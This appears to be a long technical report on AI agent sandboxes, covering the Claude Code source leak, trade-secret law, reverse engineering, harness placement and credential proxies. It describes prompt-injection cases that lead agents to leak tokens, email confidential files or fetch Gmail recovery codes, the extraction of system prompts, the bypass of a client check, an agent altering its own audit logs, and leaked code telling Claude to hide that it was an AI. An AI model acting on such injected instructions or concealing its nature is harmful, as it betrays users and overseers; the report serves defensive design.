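The code contained 44 feature flags, switches that keep unfinished features turned off. These features included an always-on assistant called Kairos, a planning mode that could think for up to 30 minutes, and a virtual pet, whose launch dates were also in the code. Axios reported that the leak also exposed internal data on how well Anthropic's models performed.

Anthropic lost the secrecy of these plans, but it is much less certain that a rival gained from them. The idea of an always-on agent was not new in March, so the ones Meta and OpenAI released in September may not have drawn on the plans. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, by Engineer's Codex, describes Kairos as similar to OpenClaw, an agent that already existed. A rival would also have had to guess which features Anthropic would release, as AprilNEA did with Antspace.

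Anthropic does not seem to have treated the flags as a serious secret afterwards. An outside company examined the downloadable program in July and still found a flag containing the name Kairos.

### Engineering that rivals can copy

Copying is the best-documented loss. According to Claw-Code's published description, its developers studied the leaked code directly and compared their version with a stored copy. Another developer removed the data collection and safety instructions from the original, switched on its unreleased features, and released the result.

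The commercial value of this copying is harder to establish. Nolan points out that some of Claude Code's abilities come from its harness, so a rival could use the leaked harness to improve its own product. Engineer's Codex suggests that other companies' models might write better code in it, but gives no test results. Claw-Code's GitHub stars measure interest in the project, and many of the people who starred it may have kept paying for Claude Code. Its users also still needed a model, which the leak did not provide. Much of what they could now read was already available, because Anthropic had always included many of the model's instructions in the program customers downloaded.

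Anthropic's defences against copying lost more of their value, because some worked best when they were secret. Claude Code could add decoy tools to its instructions to spoil the data of a rival that recorded its activity to train a competing model. Rivals who know about the decoys can look for ways around them, and one analyst estimated that a determined team could succeed within an hour.

The leak also drew attention to a check that helped Anthropic block unofficial programs from using its service. Within a day, a developer announced that he had worked out how to pass it. AkitaOnRails attributes this to the leak, but the developer said he had extracted the method from the compiled program, which every customer already had. The leak may therefore only have made the check fail sooner. The check depended on a hidden value that was the same for every user of a given version, so one person who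 found it could enable everyone else to pass.

### Knowledge useful to attackers

Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that the code could reveal how Anthropic's internal systems worked and help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards. CPO Magazine also listed newly discovered vulnerabilities among the risks. Neither described an attack that had taken place.

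The Gemini case is firmer evidence that readable code helps people look for weaknesses, though the researchers did not get beyond what the sandbox was allowed to reach. Attackers can learn a lot about a program without its source code, so it would be hard to show that a particular attack on Claude Code depended on the leak.

### Reputation and revenue

The leak brought Anthropic a lot of bad publicity. Ghaffary and Anderson wrote in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code* that it raised questions about security at a company that had built its brand on safety. The takedown of unrelated projects added to the criticism. TechDaily reported predictions of a shareholder lawsuit.

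A company can regret an embarrassing disclosure even if it gives rivals nothing useful. Some of the embarrassment here came from the code itself. One function was 3,167 lines long. A comment recorded that a fault had been wasting about 250,000 requests a day. Another part of the program instructed Claude to hide that it was an AI when Anthropic's employees used it on public software projects.

The available financial figures show no obvious loss of business. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion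 in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, which began the day after the leak.

Growth then slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) attributes this mainly to stronger competing models and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, with a possible seasonal effect. He does not mention the leak. van Ess (*How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, 2026) searched Anthropic's share-sale filing for dated examples of things that went wrong. He lists a hacking campaign, a service outage, a consumer-protection inquiry and Anthropic's disabling of two models after the US imposed export restrictions, but not the leak. His list covers only part of the filing, so the leak may appear elsewhere in it.

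Revenue might have grown even faster without the leak, and the figures cover the whole company, not just Claude Code. Still, they make a large, immediate loss of customers very unlikely. If leaking half a million lines of code did so little visible damage, leaking a tool list or a product name from a sandbox will probably do less. The amount leaked is a poor guide to some kinds of harm, though, because a single working password can be more dangerous than an entire program.

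### Benefits to users and researchers

Users can work more effectively when they know what the agent's machine contains and where its limits are. A list of installed packages helps, as in the charting library example. Users also benefited from the Claude Code leak, which revealed that the program read at most 2,000 lines of a file at a time and cut off long results without telling them. One user published project instructions that had Claude read large files in sections. Anthropic could have documented these limits without revealing any source code.

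Disclosure also lets outsiders check some of a provider's claims about isolation. Willison objects that most sandbox products lack detailed documentation, so he cannot tell how far to trust them. A customer choosing between two agents has the same problem if both companies just call their sandboxes secure. Willison praised Anthropic's overview as an exception. It names the isolation method for each product and describes risks that the company had missed. Reading it persuaded him to try Anthropic's open-source sandboxing tool, so disclosure can also bring a provider users.

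From inside a sandbox, users can see which kernel it appears to run and test whether it blocks a connection to a forbidden website. But they need the provider's documentation or an independent audit, not just a leaked instruction file, to learn how the host separates them from other tenants or whether the provider has fixed a flaw in the virtual machine software.

Researchers who examine a sandbox can also find mistakes that the provider missed, such as the confidential data definitions left in Gemini's sandbox. A provider that discourages people from examining its sandbox may learn about such a mistake only after others have.

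### Trade secrets, copyright and contracts

In the United States, a trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Its owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret, such as restricting access and having employees sign confidentiality agreements. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue people who obtain a secret by improper means, including theft, bribery and deception.

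Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by studying it, and the Act does not count this as improper. A food company may buy a rival's sauce and analyse it to discover the recipe, but it may not bribe the rival's cook for it.

A contract can be stricter than trade-secret law. If a software licence or a website's terms of use forbid reverse engineering, the company can sue a customer who does it, even if the information is not a trade secret. But a contract binds only those who have agreed to it. If a customer posts a file online, thousands of people may read it without accepting any terms. Trade-secret law can apply to some of them, because it also covers people who use a secret when they have reason to know that someone obtained it improperly or by accident.

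Any of this is hard to enforce after a large leak. The Innovation Attorney's *The Claude Source Code Leak* points out that Anthropic's source map had no password, encryption or other access control. It argues that the available legal tools suit a case against one wrongdoer but work badly when code spreads around the world almost at once.

Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas behind it. To imitate a program lawfully, companies sometimes use a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and writes a description, and a second team builds a new program from the description alone. An AI agent can now do the second team's work overnight. According to Engineer's Codex, nobody has yet challenged using AI this way in court. Claw-Code would be a poor test case because its developers had studied the leaked code.

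The Innovation Attorney also doubts that copyright covers the parts of Claude Code that AI wrote. The share of AI-written code is growing. Anthropic stated in its filing, as van Ess quotes it, that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026.

### A case that ended without a ruling

In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, for theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, breach of contract and violation of copyright law. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials to enter OpenEvidence's service, extracted its system prompt with dozens of malicious prompts, and used what it learned to build a copycat product. Pathway replied that OpenEvidence had not identified any trade secret.

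According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the case illustrates a general problem for companies that sell AI, because a competitor can extract confidential information from a product designed to answer requests. Another firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), asked whether details a model freely gives out can still be trade secrets.

No court answered the question. OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 after Doximity, another medical technology company, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations in a separate case against Doximity. That autumn it also settled a similar suit against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The Doximity case lasted another year and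 also ended in a settlement, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026).

A 2026 ruling in another AI dispute is of little help because the judge did not have to consider what a customer may learn by examining a product. In June, she dismissed xAI's federal trade-secret suit against OpenAI for the second time and did not let xAI amend it again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that the case concerned employees who had changed jobs. The judge held that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

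No court appears to have decided whether a file in a hosted sandbox can be a trade secret if the customer can read it. A customer could argue that the provider supplied the machine, gave the agent full access to it and took no reasonable measures to hide the file. The argument would be strongest for files that OpenAI, in its README, told users to expect to see.

The provider could reply that, unlike the food company, which bought the sauce, the customer never bought a copy of the software and was using the provider's computer under terms of use. Google would have a better case than OpenAI for its internal definitions, because it treated them as highly confidential and put them in the sandbox by mistake. Courts would also have to decide how much weight to give terms that ban reverse engineering when the product itself lets the customer open the file. Until they do, researchers cannot assume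 that the rule for purchased products applies to a sandbox.

### Obfuscation and AI-assisted analysis

Companies often obfuscate the code they distribute, for example by replacing meaningful names with single letters. A source map undoes much of this, and *Inside Claude Code* compares it to a translation key. Even without a source map, a patient engineer can often work out what lightly obfuscated code does, as Jian did in 2025 with the code from Manus's sandbox.

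AI models have made reverse engineering much faster. *Reverse-engineering Claude's CLI with Kimi K3 and Ghidra* (Bustamante, 2026) describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, examined a July version of Claude Code in about an hour on one laptop, without leaked source code. Three copies of the model searched 24 megabytes of text recovered from the program, far more than most human reviewers would read. They found 287 places where the program checked a feature flag, enough to sketch a product roadmap. They also reported two medium-severity and four low-severity security flaws, and a longer list of parts that seemed sound.

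Kimi K3 wrote the article, including its severity ratings, and Bustamante's company published it on its own blog. One of the minor flaws was only a hypothesis. The test was fairly easy because much of the application was stored in the program as readable text. The result is good evidence that light obfuscation no longer delays analysis for long, but it does not measure how well stronger methods would work. Bustamante chose Kimi K3 because it had a reputation for being less restrictive than Anthropic's Fable, so a provider cannot rely on its own model's refusals to prevent this kind of analysis.

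Light obfuscation still discourages casual copying, and a company might cite it in court as one of its reasonable measures to keep a secret. But it also makes honest mistakes harder for users to find and report. Providers can benefit from running the same analysis before a release. A model could search every finished build for confidential material, which would be impractical for human reviewers.

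## Running the agent's own program inside or outside the sandbox

A company needs to obfuscate only the code it gives to users. If it runs the harness on its own servers and sends only commands to the sandbox, users never receive most of its code. The harness's location therefore largely determines which internal artefacts users can read. Chase (2026), writing for the software company LangChain, says the harness can run either inside the sandbox, next to the user's files, or elsewhere, calling the sandbox whenever it needs to execute something.

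### Two routes for a request

Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026) describes how an agent works when its harness runs inside the sandbox. The provider's server creates a sandbox containing a harness program, such as Claude Code, and starts it with the user's request. The harness adds its instructions and tool descriptions to the request and sends it all to the model. If the model replies with a command, the harness runs it on the same machine and includes the output in its next call to the model. The server collects the final answer and passes it to the user.

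In the spreadsheet request described earlier, the harness runs outside the sandbox. It adds the instructions and calls the model from the provider's servers, and the sandbox receives only the user's files and the model's commands.

| Item | Harness inside the sandbox | Harness on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Enters the sandbox | Goes to the harness and need not enter the sandbox |
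| Standing instructions | Leave with each call to the model; the user can read them | Stay outside |
| Commands | Start and finish inside | Enter from outside; the user can read them |
| Results | Leave as part of the next call to the model | Return to the harness |
| Access token for the model | Inside, in the simplest version | Outside |
| Harness code and settings | The user can read them | Stay outside |

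A harness running inside the sandbox assembles the prompt in the sandbox's memory, so a user with root access can read the instructions there even if the connection to the model is encrypted. A provider can keep some instructions out of the sandbox by having its model servers add them after the request arrives. But BestHub's *Choosing the Right Sandbox Architecture for AI Agents* lists easier leakage of intellectual property among the drawbacks of running the harness inside. Claude Code on the web appeared to use this layout in March, because AprilNEA found Claude Code itself on one of the session's disks.

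Running the agent's program outside the sandbox hides less from users than the table might suggest. Users can still see the commands that arrive in the sandbox and guess the plan behind them, and the model may repeat its instructions in conversation.

### Failures, speed and authority

Anthropic first built Managed Agents, its hosted-agent service, to run everything in one container. The harness could edit files directly, and the engineers didn't have to design connections between services. But when a container failed, the session was lost. A bug in the harness, a dropped network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside. An engineer could have found the cause by opening a shell in the container, but the container often held a customer's data, so in practice Anthropic could not debug these failures.

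Rivet adds that an agent can break its own machine in many ordinary ways, such as running a build that uses up the memory. A harness inside the sandbox then cannot report the failure or retry. It also cannot wake a sleeping sandbox to start a scheduled job, and the agent may be able to alter any permission checks or audit logs kept in the same sandbox. Rivet sells software for running the harness outside the sandbox, but Anthropic's experience supports its main point about failures.

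In Anthropic's new design, if the container stops working, the harness reports this to Claude as a failed command, and Claude can request a new container. The session log is also stored outside the container. If the harness crashes, its replacement reads the log and continues from the last event.

Moving the harness also made the service respond sooner. The typical wait for the first piece of a reply fell by about 60%, and the slowest waits fell by more than 90%. This happened because Claude can now begin while the sandbox is still starting, and a session that never runs a command skips the sandbox altogether, as Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains. Each command takes slightly longer, though, because it has to cross a network. Rivet puts the delay at roughly 10 milliseconds per command within one data centre, or two seconds over 200 commands.

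The outside layout is more work to build, though Mendral still chose it. Its *Agent harness inside vs outside sandbox* points out that ready-made harnesses for local use are built to work with files on their own machine. The loop may also run for hours, so it has to keep going when the company updates its software.

A harness outside the sandbox has more authority, which makes it a more valuable target. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends keeping billing, audit logs and human approvals there, and Rivet recommends giving the harness tools that query private databases, with credentials the sandbox should not hold. The model decides when to use those tools, possibly after reading an attacker's instructions in a file, and the sandbox cannot limit what they do. Rivet argues that the layout is secure because the agent's tools are only calls into the sandbox, and nothing lets the agent run code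 on the harness's machine. That argument holds for a tool that runs shell commands but does not cover the database tools. The harness therefore needs its own permission checks and has to treat everything the sandbox returns as untrusted.

OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* gives two reasons for running the harness outside the sandbox. Doing so keeps credentials away from code the model writes and lets a task survive the loss of its container. Secrecy does not seem to be the providers' main motive, since OpenAI publishes the source code of the Codex harness even though it runs that harness on its own servers for customers of its Agents API.

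### Claude Cowork's change of layout

Claude Cowork at first ran the harness inside its virtual machine. Claude ran there as an ordinary Linux user and had no indication that it was in a sandbox. No program outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from the machine's limits. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive prompt injection, or a tired user who clicks "allow", can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

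In the original layout, Cowork stopped working entirely if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent loop out to the user's desktop and left code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now reply when the virtual machine crashes.

Anthropic judges that moving the harness out of the virtual machine had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the agent's code can use. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside its kernel and would hold even if the agent gained root access. The argument is convincing for code that runs in the virtual machine, but it does not cover the harness. A flaw in the harness could now do more damage because the virtual machine no longer contains it.

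Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. These are small programs that connect Claude to other software through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit and tended to break when it was updated, and some could not reach the local databases they needed. Administrators now decide which servers to allow, as they would for any other installed program. This seems the riskier of the two moves, because the servers lose the virtual machine's protection completely.

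Neither move hid anything from Cowork's users, because both sides of the sandbox boundary are on a computer they own. A harness outside the sandbox is hidden from users only if it runs on a machine they don't control.

### External sandboxes

In November 2026, Simon Willison and the AI research lab Prime Radiant released tools that let developers run an agent's program outside the sandbox on their own computers. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes. One runs code in WebAssembly, a format for running programs in a restricted environment. Another uses Apple's containers, and the third uses QEMU, a program that simulates a whole computer. Each gives the agent a Linux system that can access only the folders and network hosts the developer allows.

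All three accept the same requests, so a developer can replace one with another without changing the agent. The developer configures the coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) to send its code to the sandbox over a connection that stays within the computer. Willison (2026) explains in *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”* that the aim was partly to make it safer to try models that run locally, whose mistakes might otherwise damage the machine.

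O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, agrees with the division. An agent has to read a project's files to plan a change, but the code it runs doesn't need the developer's login keys. He objects that real projects depend on local databases and internal services. If the sandbox can't reach them, the tests fail, and developers may loosen the network rules until little isolation is left. The pattern also depends on every command going to the sandbox, because a command the harness runs directly has the developer's own access.

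### Sandboxes that customers supply

When customers of Anthropic or OpenAI supply their own sandbox, they need a program to connect it to the provider's harness. In the setup described in Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, Anthropic puts each new session in a queue. A program on the customer's machine, called a worker, claims the session and downloads any saved memory and the agent's skills, which are instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. Claude then sends requests for actions from Anthropic's side, and the worker carries them out and posts the results.

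OpenAI's equivalent is a program called the executor. It opens a connection to OpenAI and waits for commands, so the customer does not have to accept incoming connections. The executor needs a key, and OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* warns that code written by the agent can read it. OpenAI therefore limits the key to connecting environments. Anthropic's equivalent key is more powerful, because its holder can take sessions from the queue and submit results. Anthropic's *Security model* suggests separate queues for groups of users that should not trust one another.

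Customers can inspect everything on their side. Cloudflare's *Claude Managed Agents*, for example, offers a dashboard where they can read logs and open a shell in a running sandbox. But according to Daytona, which hosts such sandboxes, the model calls, the agent loop and the session history stay with Anthropic.

A customer that runs its own sandbox still sends some data to the provider. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* states that the customer's files and repositories do not leave the customer's systems, but Anthropic's documentation adds that the results of commands still go to Anthropic because the model needs them. If the agent prints a contract to read it, Anthropic receives the text of the contract even though the file stays where it is. Running the sandbox also does not change how long the provider keeps the conversation. OpenAI's *Agents API* states that the service stores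 session state and cannot offer zero data retention, whoever runs the sandbox.

Rivet wrote in July that the industry was moving towards running the harness outside the sandbox, but Anthropic still offers both layouts. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes a service that runs a full Claude Code process on the customer's infrastructure for each session. Only the conversation, including any code Claude reads, goes to Anthropic. Anthropic says customers can also host the whole Managed Agents service themselves, which puts the provider's harness on machines the customer controls.

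### What has to stay inside

Wherever the harness runs, the interpreters, the libraries and the program that receives commands must stay in the sandbox, though that program can be very small. Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* describes a system for Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many servers. The system keeps idle sandboxes running until they are needed. Each contains a tiny program that waits for a session number and then starts Anthropic's worker. Network rules let only one outside program, the dispatcher, send that number, and the system deletes the sandbox after one session.

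Some instructions also belong inside the sandbox. OpenAI advises developers to put long task descriptions in files in the agent's workspace, and Anthropic's worker copies skills there. A company that writes a valuable method into a skill therefore exposes it to anyone who can read the sandbox, even if the company's harness runs on a server elsewhere.

The agent's own commands can change these files as well. Anthropic lets customers attach a memory store as read-only, but this protects only the original on its servers. A shell command can still alter the copy in the sandbox, and Claude may read the altered version later in the session.

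Providers can often remove the sensitive parts of a file instead of the whole file. The open-source project *agent-sandbox* gives its agent a copy of the network allowlist so that the agent doesn't try sites it cannot reach. The copy omits everything related to credentials. According to the project, the agent could discover the rest by testing which sites respond.

### Checking an image before release

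An image is easier to review when it contains little. *Build a Claude Managed Agent with Vercel Sandbox* (Zhou, 2026) creates a snapshot by adding one short program and two software packages to a standard system. The program contains a placeholder in place of its key. A reviewer could read all of the custom code in a few minutes.

The build process can then remove debugging data and stop if any remains. The search of finished programs for code names and confidential formats can also cover internal addresses and keys. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers never to put keys in images, source code or logs.

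As a final check, the provider can start a sandbox from the finished image and examine it with the same access a user will have. If the provider uses snapshots of running machines, the check has to include memory, because a password that a setup program loaded earlier may still be there. Zhou rebuilds the snapshot whenever the program or one of its main packages changes, and each rebuild needs a new check.

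Customers of OpenAI's hosted sandboxes can enforce such a check with a setup command. If the command reports a failure, the agent does not start. OpenAI suggests using the command to confirm that required files are present, but it could also look for files that should be absent.

Customers who supply their own sandbox have to review it themselves, because Anthropic does not inspect their images and says it could not detect a malicious component in one. It recommends running the agent's programs without root access and making the system's main disk read-only, which leaves users with less freedom than Manus's users have.

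These customers also have to watch for data left over from earlier sessions. Anthropic's worker deletes its copy of the agent's memory at the end of a session, but a worker that crashes leaves the copy behind. If the next session uses the same disk, the customer has to delete the leftover copy first.

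## Keeping passwords and keys away from the agent

Providers can accept users reading most files in a sandbox, but not working passwords or keys, because anyone who has one can use it to act in someone else's name, for example by reading a database, sending email or running up a bill. Anyone who saw the name Antspace in Anthropic's program learned only of a possible product, whereas a key to Anthropic's servers would have given them power over those servers.

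The first version of Anthropic's Managed Agents ran Claude's code in the same container as the access tokens. To get the tokens, an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read the container's settings. Anthropic explains that the attacker could then use the tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions and assign work to those sessions.

Unlike a leaked product name, which can't be made secret again, a leaked key can be cancelled. But the owner has to notice the leak first, and cancelling the key doesn't undo what a thief has already done with it.

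### Four limits on a key

How much a thief can do with a stolen key depends partly on its scope, the set of actions and accounts it covers. For example, the key that connects a self-hosted sandbox to OpenAI permits only that connection.

Short token lifetimes help because thefts often go unnoticed. A token that expires after an hour is useless the next day, even if its owner never learns that someone copied it. For services that charge per request, such as AI models, a spending cap limits the bill.

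The fourth property is whether the key works outside the sandbox. If a service accepts a token only from the machine that received it, an attacker who copies the token to a laptop can't use it there. But an attacker who controls the agent can still use the token from inside the sandbox.

A scoped token is a credential limited to one session, account or task, and it usually expires soon. Anthropic considers narrow scope insufficient by itself, because it relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic prefers to put tokens where code in the sandbox can't reach them. Many systems still leave some credential in the sandbox, if only to identify the session, so the four limits remain important.

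### The Perplexity Computer dispute

In March 2026 a researcher and Perplexity, an AI search company, disagreed publicly about how much access one such credential gave. The company's agent, Perplexity Computer, runs tasks in a hosted sandbox and uses Claude as a coding assistant. The researcher, Yousif Astarabadi, said on X that he had extracted the credential for Claude and used it on his own laptop. According to PiunikaWeb, he used it heavily and saw no charges on his account. He concluded that he had Perplexity's master key and that the company was paying for unrestricted access.

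Denis Yarats, a co-founder of Perplexity, replied that it was a temporary session token for Astarabadi's own account. Perplexity sends all its Claude traffic through its own proxy service and bills each request to the user. Yarats thought a slight delay in billing had probably misled Astarabadi. The session eventually generated 197 billing events, and Perplexity revoked the token as soon as it saw the post.

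Astarabadi accepted the correction about billing but still objected that the token had worked outside the sandbox. He warned that a malicious web page might trick another user's agent into revealing a token, which an attacker could use from anywhere until it expired.

Yarats's correction makes the incident much less serious for Perplexity, since a master key could have exposed the company to unlimited costs. The billing events are specific evidence for his account, although the number comes from Perplexity. They show that the company was counting the requests, but not that a cap would have stopped them. The correction also makes Astarabadi's remaining objection more important to customers, because a user whose token is stolen would be billed for the thief's requests.

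By July, Perplexity Computer was running on a new sandbox system called SPACE, which Perplexity says every Computer session uses (Karo, 2026, *What Is Perplexity SPACE?*). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SPACE isolates each session's credentials and stores no passwords or keys in the sandbox. If the token for Claude is also kept outside, a thief can no longer copy it from the sandbox. SPACE can save a sandbox's memory as often as every minute and keep the copies for up to a week, so any key inside the sandbox could end up in those copies too.

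### An illustrative comparison

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a thief steals a company's master key, which has no spending cap or expiry date and works for every customer account. The company notices 12 hours later and cancels it. Another thief steals a token that works for one account, expires after an hour and has a $20 cap.

| | Master key | Scoped token |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts within reach | All | One |
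| Loss if the thief spends $10 a minute | $7,200 | $20, reached after 2 minutes |
| Loss if the thief spends 10 cents a minute | $72 | $6, when the token expires |

For the scoped token, the largest possible loss is the smaller of two amounts:

maximum loss = the lower of the cap and (spending per minute × minutes left)

The cap limits how much a thief can spend quickly, and the expiry time stops a thief who spends too slowly to reach the cap. Without the cap, a thief could spend $600 in the hour.

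The cap also has to work without much delay. If the service counts spending five minutes late, the fast thief reaches the $20 cap after two minutes but can continue until the seventh, for a total of $70. A billing delay like Perplexity's would weaken a cap that relied on the same records.

These sums don't include losses from stolen data. A thief might copy all of a customer's records in the first minute, before the cap or the expiry time has any effect. The single-account limit helps more, because it stops the thief from getting other customers' records.

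### How a credential proxy works

A credential proxy is a service outside the sandbox that adds the real key to an approved request. Suppose an agent in an OpenAI-hosted sandbox needs to look up bug reports on GitHub. The developer stores a GitHub token in what OpenAI calls a vault and specifies which host may receive it. When the sandbox starts, it gets only a placeholder, a string that is useless on its own, in an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read).

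The agent writes a program that reads the variable and puts the placeholder where the token would normally go in its request to GitHub. The request leaves the sandbox through the proxy.

To find the placeholder, the proxy has to read the request, but programs normally encrypt their web traffic. Cloudflare (2026) therefore creates a temporary certificate authority with its own private key for each sandbox, and makes the sandbox trust it. The proxy can then decrypt a request, change it and encrypt it again. The private key stays outside the sandbox.

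Next, the proxy checks the destination. OpenAI keeps one list of hosts the sandbox can contact and another of hosts that can receive a particular secret, so a program may be able to contact a website that the proxy will never send the GitHub token to. If an attacker gets the agent to send the placeholder to a site that isn't on the second list, the attacker receives a useless string. The open-source agent OpenClaw also refuses to forward unrecognised strings that look like placeholders.

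If the destination is approved, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub. GitHub returns the bug reports, and the program receives them as if it had used the token itself.

A response can also contain a new credential, especially a token issued during a login. Sandboxes from the container software company Docker normally replace the token with a placeholder before the response reaches the agent. Docker warns that turning this off sends the real token into the sandbox.

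A placeholder doesn't work when a program inside the sandbox needs the real secret for a calculation, such as signing a request. For such tasks, OpenAI advises developers to keep the secret in their own application and give the agent a tool that requests the signature. Anthropic says some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, so the provider may have to redirect their traffic at the network level. A tool that makes the whole request from outside the sandbox avoids the decryption step, but each service needs its own tool.

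When a developer replaces a key in Anthropic's vaults, running sessions pick up the new one on their next call, whereas OpenAI requires a new session. A developer who suspects that a key in OpenAI's vault was stolen must stop any running session and cancel the key at GitHub, because deleting it from the vault does neither.

### Deno, Claude Code on the web and Cowork

Deno offered placeholders in the hosted sandbox it launched in February 2026. Willison (2026) called them his favourite feature and noted that the cloud company Fly had a similar tool. Deno's *Security* explains that the sandbox can contact any website unless the customer restricts it, but the real key goes only to hosts the customer has approved for it. A mistake in the general network rules could therefore expose the customer's files but not the key.

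In Claude Code on the web, the sandbox holds a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy for Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. When Claude sends changes to GitHub, the proxy verifies the credential and checks the request, then attaches the user's real token (Anthropic, *Beyond permission prompts*, 2025).

Besides checking the destination, this proxy limits what Claude can do on GitHub. Claude can send changes only to the branch (a separate line of changes within a project) it is working on, and its requests through GitHub's programming interface reach only the repositories attached to the session. The proxy can set these limits because Anthropic built it for git, whereas Deno's substitution is general-purpose and protects keys for many services.

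This protection does not extend to other services. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* states that the product has no dedicated store for secrets. If a developer adds a database password as an environment variable, any command Claude runs can read it, and so can anyone else who uses that environment. Anthropic advises against adding credentials there. A developer whose tests need a password must either expose it or skip those tests.

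Cowork runs on the user's desktop, where the user's credentials stay in the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords. The virtual machine receives a token limited to the session, which Anthropic can revoke without cancelling those credentials.

| System | What the sandbox holds | Where the real credential stays | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deno Sandbox | Placeholder | With Deno's hosting service | Is this host approved for the key? |
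| Claude Code on the web, for GitHub | Credential for the git proxy | Outside the virtual machine | Are the repository and branch allowed? |
| Claude Cowork | Session token | The user's keychain | Does a request to Anthropic carry this session's token? |

Deno's placeholder is useless by itself, but the other two systems leave a limited credential in the sandbox, so their security also depends on what that credential can access and how long it lasts.

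### Secrets for setup only

OpenAI's Codex cloud protects some secrets by removing them before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, secrets are available only during setup, when a script may need, for example, a password to download a company's private software packages. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Codex Cloud Environments* that ordinary environment variables remain readable throughout the task, so a customer who enters a password as an ordinary variable instead of a secret exposes it to the agent.

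Removing a key after setup is simpler than using a proxy, because the agent can't misuse a key that is no longer there. But it doesn't help if the agent needs the key while it works, for example to test a program against a private service. The setup script can also save a copy of the password in a configuration file. Removing the original variable doesn't delete that copy, so the script should delete it before finishing.

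Another approach, which the password manager 1Password offers for Codex, is to supply a credential only when the agent needs it. In *Secure your Codex workflows without exposing secrets*, 1P_Blake (2026) writes for the company that 1Password limits each credential to the task and keeps it out of the model's context window, the text the model can read at one time. This reduces the risk that the model repeats a password in its answer. But a password kept out of the context window can still be in the sandbox, where programs can use it. OpenAI warns that if a developer injects a stored secret into the sandbox, code written by the agent can read it.

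### Logged-in browsers

Agents that use websites through a browser are harder to protect. After a user logs in, the website usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each later request. The website accepts the cookie as proof that the user has logged in, so the cookie works much like a temporary key.

Users can keep a password from the agent by taking control of the browser and typing it in themselves. OpenAI's computer-using agent, for instance, stops when it needs login details. This works only if the harness doesn't send the model screenshots or a record of the user's typing during the login. The user also has to trust the sandbox, because a malicious program running there might record the password.

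When the agent resumes, the cookie is still in its browser. The user has kept the password private but has still given the agent a logged-in account. This login often gives broad access and may last for days or weeks. Some websites limit the damage by requiring the password again before a payment or a change to the account, but many ordinary actions don't require it.

Some command-line agents can log in without bringing the session into the sandbox. In Docker's system, the user signs in to OpenAI through a browser on their own computer, and the tokens go to that computer's keychain. This works because the agent only has to send requests to OpenAI. But an agent that clicks through a customer's account pages usually needs a browser that is already logged in.

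An attacker may be able to use a logged-in session without stealing the cookie. Willison describes how the browser company Brave found that a malicious Reddit post could mislead the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser into getting an account-recovery code from the user's open Gmail session. The attacker didn't need the Gmail password because the browser was already logged in.

Users can reduce this risk by giving the agent a separate account with limited rights and logging out when the task is done. A shopping agent with its own store account and a prepaid card could waste the money on the card, but it couldn't read the user's email.

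### Misuse of permitted actions

A credential proxy has no way to check whether the user wanted a permitted action. Suppose a user lets an agent send email, and the agent reads a malicious document containing instructions to email a confidential contract to a stranger. If the agent follows them, its request goes to the approved email service, so the proxy adds the real key and the stranger receives the contract, even though the key stays secret.

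The theft can be hard to recognise afterwards because, as Anthropic notes, only a successful, authorised request is recorded in the log. Anthropic recommends inspecting tool output before the model reads it, but acknowledges that this defence is imperfect.

Limiting what an agent can do is more reliable than trying to infer why it acts. An agent that only answers questions about a database needs permission to read it but not to change it. In OpenAI's GitHub example, the agent gets two tools, one for searching bug reports and one for reading them, and neither can change the project's code. A read-only agent can still reveal what it reads if it can send data out, so developers also have to limit which records it can see.

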